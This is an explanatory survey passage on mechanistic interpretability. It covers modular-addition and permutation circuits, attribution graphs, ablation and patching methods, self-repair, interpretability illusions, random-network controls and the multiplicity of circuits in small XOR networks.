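The account is less exact about how the network multiplies. Most of the 512 neurons behave roughly like products of sines and cosines, but 79 do not fit a single frequency well. Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training. They kept only the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network and found that the loss began to fall well before performance on unseen pairs improved. The circuit had formed gradually, and the sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorized.

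### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that transformers can do modular addition in different ways. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with a version whose attention shares were constant, both trained to add modulo 59. Both networks answered correctly and arranged the numbers in circles. The standard one used the method just described, which they call the clock. Constant attention makes multiplication harder, and the other network used a method they call the pizza, which needs only absolute values.

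The pizza method averages the two points. On the clock face, the midpoint for 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.067), at 15 degrees from the centre. The midpoint for 8 and 5, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees. These directions are opposite, but doubling either angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to identify that line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices around it. It can double the angle with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

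The method has a weakness. The points for 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint for 9 and 3. The network can't tell these sums apart. The logits contain the same weakness as an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The factor is 0.71 for 8 + 5, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 10 + 4. When an odd number of points, such as 59, is spaced evenly around a circle, no two are exactly opposite, and using several circles protects the network from pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them. With only one circle left in the embedding, the pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs, and with three it was right on 91.4%.

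Zhong and colleagues measured these differences in two ways. First, they divided the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* by its spread among all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza, where the difference largely determines the logit. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one. Second, they compared the effects of nudging each of the two input vectors. A pizza uses only the vectors' average, so nudging either one should have the same effect, whereas in a clock the effect of nudging one depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

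A formula can fit a network's outputs fairly well even when the network uses a different algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, but the clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula might have taken 75% for a decent first approximation.

The two methods are also not the only options. By mixing constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the researchers found a fairly sharp transition from pizzas to clocks, with some possible hybrids that use one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about a third of all their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles in the first place, and they left the others for later study. Even "pizza" covers several circuits, since they define it by the pattern in the logits and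 not by the exact steps that produce it. The more abstract procedure that clocks and pizzas share, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. (The theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Here each frequency supplies something like one remainder.)

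### A dispute about permutations

The clock and pizza algorithms came from different networks, but in the next case two teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about which algorithm it used.

The task was to combine permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, or rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. The permutations form a group, and the numbers under modular addition are a simpler example of one. Each network had one hidden layer. It took two permutations, *a* and *b*, as input and had to output their product *ab*, which means *b* followed by *a*.

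Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. For modular addition the matrices can be rotations, which makes the clock a special case. In their account, the network

1. looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*),
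2. multiplies them in the hidden layer to get ρ(*ab*), and
3. gives each candidate *c* the score tr(ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*<sup>−1</sup>)), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

The score is easy to understand if ρ turns each permutation into a matrix of zeros and ones, because the trace then counts the objects that the permutation leaves in place. For *ab* followed by the inverse of *c*, the trace counts the objects that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, which is all five only when *c* is the correct answer.

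The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding matrices had rank 17 out of a possible 120, exactly the rank those two representations require. Removing the unexplained part of the logits did not change the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that the input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value formed a coset, such as all 24 permutations that send the object in place 5 to place 2.

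One of their examples amounts to a neuron that tests whether the product sends the object in place 5 to place 1. Permutation *b* first sends that object to some place, and *a* has to take the object from there to place 1. The neuron's two inputs are

from *a*: 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, if *a* fills place 1 from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

from *b*: −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, if *b* sends the object in place 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

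If *b* sends the object to place 2 and *a* fills place 1 from place 2, the inputs are −2 and 2, which sum to zero. The sum is zero only when the places match, so a positive sum rules out this destination. A negative sum would too, but the ReLU turns it into zero, so other neurons with the signs reversed have to detect those cases. With 25 such tests, one for each starting place and destination, the network can identify any permutation.

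The logits were not enough to tell which account was right. Every object that *ab* and *c* send to the same place puts them in one more shared coset, so counting shared cosets and taking the trace give nearly the same scores. Stander and colleagues therefore intervened in the hidden layer. If each neuron tests whether two numbers cancel, reversing the signs of both inputs should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should destroy it. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with one. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which the network had never been trained with, so that each neuron could respond to negative sums as well. The loss, already tiny, fell by a factor of several million, an improvement that nothing in the matrix account had suggested.

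This looked like a win for cosets, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. In the main representation, the matrices are 4 × 4, and they permute five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. (For permutations of four objects, the vectors point to the corners of an ordinary tetrahedron.) Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, *b* and *b′*, and all the neurons in a circuit share another vector, *a*. If we now call the two input permutations *x* and *y* and the candidate answer *z*, the neuron's weights are, up to scale,

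from *x*: b · ρ(x)a

from *y*: −a · ρ(y)b′

to *z*: −b · ρ(z)b′

The first weight is a combination of the entries of ρ(*x*), so Chughtai and colleagues were right to find representations in the embeddings. Since ρ(*x*) only permutes the five vectors, that weight takes at most five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had seen. These formulas also specify how the input and output weights of every neuron are related, which the general statement that neurons respond to cosets does not.

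Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into proofs. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. This guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation makes it weak. Trying all 14,400 pairs gives a perfect guarantee, so an explanation is useful here only if it saves time. Wu and colleagues' own explanation made the calculation three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations.

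This is the best example so far of researchers resolving a dispute about a mechanism. Closer study of the weights explained both teams' observations, and the proofs then gave a score that did not depend on anyone's preferences among explanations. The resolution is incomplete for the other 55% of networks, which may work differently or just be harder to bound. A good guarantee also doesn't rule out a different explanation that would do just as well.

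### Attribution graphs

None of this transfers directly to a language model, because nobody can list all its inputs or write down the task in advance. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces the computation on one prompt at a time, in a substitute for the model.

A replacement model substitutes the features of a trained cross-layer transcoder for the neurons in a language model's MLP layers. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so matching it was harder than on ordinary text.

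The replacement model agrees with the original on half the prompts, which is too little for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. If an MLP layer's output has the value 5 in some coordinate and the transcoder produces 4.2, an error term adds the missing 0.8. They also fix the attention shares at their values in the original. The corrected model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. They compare the corrected model to a local approximation of a curve, which matches the curve at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

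The corrections make the direct effects between features linear. The effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = a<sub>s</sub> · w<sub>s→t</sub>

where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of *s* and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection on this prompt. An attribution graph has features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs as its nodes, and these effects as its edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. An algorithm prunes the graph to about a tenth of its nodes at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and researchers then group similar features by hand. The graph can record that an attention head carried information from one token to another, but with the attention shares fixed it can't explain why the head looked there.

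In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using 30 million features. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorized the association. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". Another path bypassed the Texas features, so the model seems to have done both.

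The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their usual activation or further below zero. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. The team also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

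The swap is strong evidence that the state features can control the answer, but it does not show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment was also automatic, because the procedure held features at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which forced the direct effects up to that layer to match. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's output.

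Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers write that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What replications found

Other groups could soon try the method, because the tools described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) work on models with public weights. In a joint report from five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe replications on small models such as Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the original findings held up, and the graphs were generally sensible. But error terms often took up so much of the graph that nobody could trace the important paths.

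The interpretability company Goodfire chose a task that researchers had already explained in another way. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 11. An earlier study had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports features that activate before large numbers in ordinary text, as one would hope. But the most influential feature for one of the answers promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14. Part of the difference may be because Goodfire selected its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study had combined many.

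An attribution graph describes how a model processes a single prompt. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors use addition to illustrate this limitation. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Researchers who compared many sums found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, much as the small transformer does with circles. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain lookup features, each for a particular combination of inputs, so someone who saw only the graphs could easily conclude that the model looks its sums up in a table. Transcoders can produce such features because training rewards them for accurate and sparse reconstructions, and they can achieve both while breaking a curve into separate pieces.

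## How do experiments test a proposed mechanism?

An explanation of a network implies that some changes to its internals will alter the output in a particular way and others will not affect it. Researchers can test the explanation by making these changes. One such experiment replaced the features for Texas with those for California. Other experiments differ mainly in what researchers substitute for the original activation and how far they let the change spread.

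### Ablation, patching and scrubbing

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Suppose an attention head adds 4 to some coordinate of the residual stream in sentences that mention John first, and 6 in sentences that mention Mary first. Zero ablation replaces both values with 0. Mean ablation replaces both with 5, the average. Resampling ablation replaces each with the head's value on another input, which is either 4 or 6. Later layers may depend on a value of roughly 5 in that coordinate, in which case zero ablation disrupts them for reasons unrelated to names. The other two methods remove only what varies between the sentences.

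Activation patching takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate with landmarks. The first run is on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second is on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second with one component's activation copied from the first. If LD is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

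(LD<sub>patched</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (LD<sub>clean</sub> − LD<sub>corrupted</sub>)

If the value is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5, so patching the component restores half of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

A patched activation affects everything downstream of it. If head A influences the output directly and also through head B, patching A mixes the two effects. Path patching passes the new value of A only to chosen receivers, while the others get the old value. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops this into a formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour happens.

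Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats a hypothesis as a list of the activations that one can swap without changing the behaviour. For example, the hypothesis might be that, in a network that adds *x*, *y* and *z*, one group of neurons carries only *x* + *y*. If so, replacing the group's activations on the input (1, 4, 2) with those from (3, 2, 9) should still give 7, because *x* + *y* is 5 for both inputs. The full method does this separately for every path from input to output. It is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

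### Interchange intervention accuracy

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input, in a way that should change the output, and compares the result with what the hypothesis predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of neurons carries *x* + *y*. If we run the network on (1, 4, 2) with the group's activations taken from (3, 5, 9), the hypothesis predicts 8 + 2 = 10. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct. If the neurons carried only *x*, the output would be 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. With numbers chosen at random from 1 to 10, the prediction would then be correct only when both inputs had the same *y*, so the IIA would be 10%.

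Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can distinguish networks that behave identically. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer on all four combinations. The hypothesis has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped across 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which gives 32 possible swaps. Six swaps produced a different output from the one the hypothesis predicted, for an IIA of 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised IIA to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

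Even a perfect score can be uninformative. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested what each layer represented. The hypothesis that the network had already added the numbers scored perfectly in every layer, even the early ones, where hypotheses that kept the numbers separate also scored high. This is probably because swapping in enough of a layer's activations from another input carries over all three of that input's numbers, so the output becomes their total whether or not the network has added them by that layer.

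*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) expresses all of these methods in one theory. In this theory, a hypothesis is a simpler causal model, and the experiments test whether that model matches the network under intervention.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used several of these methods to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two names' scores was 3.56.

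The team worked backwards from the output, using path patching to replace each head's direct contribution to the scores with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of these, the name movers, put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, the team calculated from the weights what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

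Next they looked for heads that influence the name movers' queries, and found four. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend mostly to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. They depend on duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" back to the first, and on induction heads, which detect the repetition with the help of previous-token heads. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. A group of backup heads brings the circuit to 26 heads in seven classes. The circuit identifies the names in the sentence, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

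Wang and colleagues then proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let *F* be the average difference between the two names' scores, *M* the whole model, and *C* the circuit, run with all other heads mean-ablated. *M*∖*K* means the model without the heads in a set *K*.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit.
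- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit, there is a set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* makes a large difference to the circuit.

Testing for completeness can detect redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, the circuit is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that copy from both the model and the circuit, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other copy.

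The circuit's score difference was 0.46 below the model's, a recovery of 87%. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original difference. The circuit seemed complete when the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, nearly the entire effect. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, so it would have been the better explanation on faithfulness alone, but removing random sets was enough to show that it was incomplete.

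When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5% because, unexpectedly, backup heads took over. They picked out the eight backup heads with the largest direct effect. Before the removal, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while one had seemed to copy subjects instead. The team suspected that the backup heads were a result of dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

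If the explanation is right and the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but not good evidence that these particular heads detect it.

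### Information, use and role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience and lists what an experiment can leave open: whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit is the right thing to study, whether the network uses the information found there, what the component does with it, how the components depend on each other, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. It adds that every answer depends partly on the measurement method.

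A network can contain information that it doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies its input *x*:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h<sub>1</sub> + 2 · h<sub>2</sub> + 1 · h<sub>3</sub> = x

A probe can read *x* perfectly from h<sub>1</sub>, but the output weight of h<sub>1</sub> is zero, so the output doesn't depend on it. Hu and colleagues cite similar findings in brains. Activity in much of the human visual system carries information about the kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize it.

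Changing an activation can show that the network uses it, but the component's role may still be unclear. In the indirect-object circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads could have been passing on which name was repeated or where it stood. An ordinary ablation would have reduced performance in either case, so Wang and colleagues instead replaced these heads' output with the same heads' output on other sentences. When the repeated name was different but in the same place, the replacement had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. When the position information was different, it had at least 88%. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position.

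### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing its key words, as with the Colosseum, and adding random noise to those words' vectors. Earlier work with noise had found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the words. In the indirect-object task, the two methods identified different heads. With noise, one duplicate-token head appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Noise produces inputs unlike any the model has seen, and under noise this head's usual attention pattern largely vanished.

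The choice of metric also affects the result. If the probability of the right answer is already close to zero in the corrupted run, a component that lowers it further has hardly any visible effect, so measuring probabilities can miss harmful components. The difference between two scores avoids this problem because it can fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda recommend using this difference, and replacing words instead of adding noise.

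Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which had originally scored 87%. Ablating connections gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when every token position was ablated rather than only specific ones. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average hides large errors in both directions. *Adversarial Circuit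 Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore tests this circuit and two others on the inputs where circuit and model differ most.

Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they test different things. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. For each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be part of the circuit. Resampling from another text preserves it, because the third token is third in every text, so the connection can be left out. Three automated search methods had seemed unable to find the full circuit, but they used resampling or something close to it, while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. All three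 scored perfectly when compared with the circuit for resampling.

The indirect-object task has the same ambiguity. With zero ablation, the circuit should contain everything that leads GPT-2 to produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, whereas with mean ablation it should contain only what selects the name. Either method is acceptable, but a circuit can be judged correct only for a stated ablation.

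### Self-repair

Other components often take over for an ablated head, as the backup heads did. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect (what it adds to the score of the correct next token) with how much that score fell without the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed such repair, though it was usually partial. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

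Perhaps 30% of it comes from the normalization step before the final matrix, which divides the residual stream by a scale *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S′*, which amplifies everything that is left:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score − (S/S′) · direct effect

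For an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. This drop is less than half the direct effect, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Other repair comes from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write.

A small effect of ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and a large effect can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches stopped them from singing properly, yet birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that depended on it. Removing several components together can be more informative. When researchers silenced a motor area in one half of a mouse's brain, activity there soon returned to its usual pattern.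 It did not when they silenced both halves, which suggested that each half can restore the other.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers often patch single directions instead of whole components. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping along such a direction can produce the predicted change even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

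Their copying network shows how. In normal use, h<sub>1</sub> varies but has no effect, and h<sub>2</sub> could have an effect but is always zero. Run the network on *x* = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from *x* = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The result is

h = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2 · 2 + 1 = 5

The patch uses the variation in h<sub>1</sub> to switch on h<sub>2</sub>, which produces the same output as patching h<sub>3</sub>, the unit that actually carries the signal.

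They found something similar in GPT-2 small. Distributed alignment search produced a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching this direction reduced the average score difference between the names by 46.7%, although patching the entire layer had no such effect. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the corresponding test, where the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

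Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a good explanation can fail this test. Their example is h<sub>3</sub> itself. The part of (0, 0, 1) that the output weights can read is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But that result depends on using the vector at its own length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, which gives 5 again. The same is true of (1, 1, 0), so in this network their test doesn't detect the supposed illusion either.

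The example is poorly suited to settling the dispute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden layer would give (1, 1, 0) the role of h<sub>3</sub>, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues interpret the network as copying its input in two ways, as in *x* − *x* + *x*. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which the architecture keeps separate.

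The two teams also read the GPT-2 result differently. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues take as a failure to find anything. In their own tests, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They add that a model can halve the score difference without changing its behaviour, for example by lowering its probability for a name from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is a fair warning about the metric, but GPT-2 starts out favouring the right name by about 33 to 1, so halving the difference meaningfully lowers its confidence.

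The two groups disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. For Wu, Geiger and colleagues, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it lets us predict and control the network under intervention, and a dormant pathway would be an interesting discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues want to know what produces the answer on ordinary inputs. Steering a model through a dormant pathway can work, but that isn't evidence that the model uses the pathway when nobody intervenes. The distinction matters for editing models, because patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights. This may explain why researchers have managed to edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

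### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. This happened because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes testing interpretability methods in a similar way, on networks with random weights. These networks have the same architecture as the trained network but have learned nothing, so if a method finds a mechanism in them too, finding one in the trained network is not evidence that the network learned it.

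The comparison matters because a probe can score far above chance even when training contributed little to the score. A random network gives different words different vectors, which may be enough for a probe to distinguish a film review containing "awful" from one containing "wonderful". The baseline should therefore be the probe's accuracy on the random network rather than 50%. If the probe scores higher on the trained network than on each of 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

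Other controls test narrower claims. Researchers can randomize only one block of the network, rotate the residual stream at random, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained version. Several of these take no more compute than a single run of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such controls for causal methods as well. It also notes that researchers usually report IIA without a margin of error, even though it comes from a sample of swaps and often from a search with random elements.

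A random-network control tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. It does not compare explanations of the trained network with each other, so two incompatible circuits could both score far better in that network than in any random one.

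## Does a small network contain one circuit or many?

If a network is small enough, a computer can find and count every explanation that passes a given test. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained on logical functions of two inputs. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Two formulas for XOR

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. Two of them are

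(A or B) and not (A and B)

(not A and B) or (A and not B)

Each formula computes two intermediate values and then combines them:

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | not A and B | A and not B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas give the same answer but discard different information. In the first, the intermediate values are 1 and 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they don't show which input was 1. In the second, the intermediate values differ between those two cases but are 0 and 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

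The formulas also make different predictions about interventions. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) but replace one intermediate value with its value from a run on (1, 1). XOR is 0 for both inputs. If the replaced value is "A or B", the first formula now computes "1 and 1", so it predicts an output of 1. In the second formula, no swap between these two inputs changes anything, so it predicts 0.

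### Circuit first or algorithm first

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, as in the work on indirect objects. The other is to start from a proposed algorithm and look for its variables in the activations, as distributed alignment search does. The team tested both strategies on a network that had learned XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

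In the circuit-first strategy, they went through the possible circuits, deleted everything outside each one, and ran what was left as its own network. They called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the validation data.

They then tried to interpret each neuron of a perfect circuit as a logic gate. For every neuron, the program searched for thresholds that would turn its activations into zeros and ones, working layer by layer so that each gate was consistent with the gates feeding into it. The choice of threshold can change the gate. In a circuit from another of their XOR networks, one neuron's activation is above 0.321 only for (0, 0) and below −0.003 only for (1, 1). The neuron computes "neither A nor B" with a threshold at 0.321 and "not both" with one at −0.003. The other neurons allow similar choices, and the circuit has 24 consistent readings in all.

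For the algorithm-first strategy, they took the two formulas in the table and tried to locate each intermediate value in every possible group of neurons. A mapping was perfect if its interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, meaning every swap had the predicted effect. They counted only minimal mappings, leaving out any that another perfect mapping already covered.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 readings in total. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula. So neither search gave a unique answer to what the network computes or where.

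### Larger networks and more tasks

The team repeated the searches on many networks. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one reading. The circuit-first numbers are too low because, to save time, the program considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

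Some of this growth is unsurprising. A network of width two has 10 connections and one of width five has 40, so the wider network has about a billion times as many subsets of connections. The wider networks also have far more capacity than a two-input function needs, which leaves room for redundant routes.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three on up to six logical functions at once, with a separate output for each. The average number of explanations per function fell significantly as they added functions, up to four, and then levelled off. They had expected the fall because a network with several tasks has to use its neurons more efficiently.

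Longer training helped much less. Networks trained to a very low error had slightly fewer valid algorithms, but just as many mappings per algorithm. Random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without any training also had several explanations, so the ambiguity can't be just a side effect of training.

### Supersets and deleted parts

If a circuit works, adding a connection that makes no difference gives another circuit that works, and both count towards the 85. Six such optional connections would turn one circuit into 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, so we can't infer from the total alone how many separate mechanisms the network contains.

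Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that is small enough to work out by hand. Its output is the XOR of six nodes:

v<sub>1</sub> = B, v<sub>2</sub> = v<sub>3</sub> = A, v<sub>4</sub> = v<sub>5</sub> = A xor B, v<sub>6</sub> = B xor B = 0

The second and third nodes cancel, as do the fourth and fifth, so the output is always *B*. Of the 64 ways to keep some nodes and delete the rest, 16 still give *B* for every input. Discarding those that contain a smaller working circuit leaves five: v<sub>1</sub> alone, and four that pair v<sub>2</sub> or v<sub>3</sub> with v<sub>4</sub> or v<sub>5</sub>. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves only v<sub>1</sub>, but that is a preference for short explanations. The full network uses the other nodes too, since deleting v<sub>2</sub> alone changes the output to *A* xor *B*.

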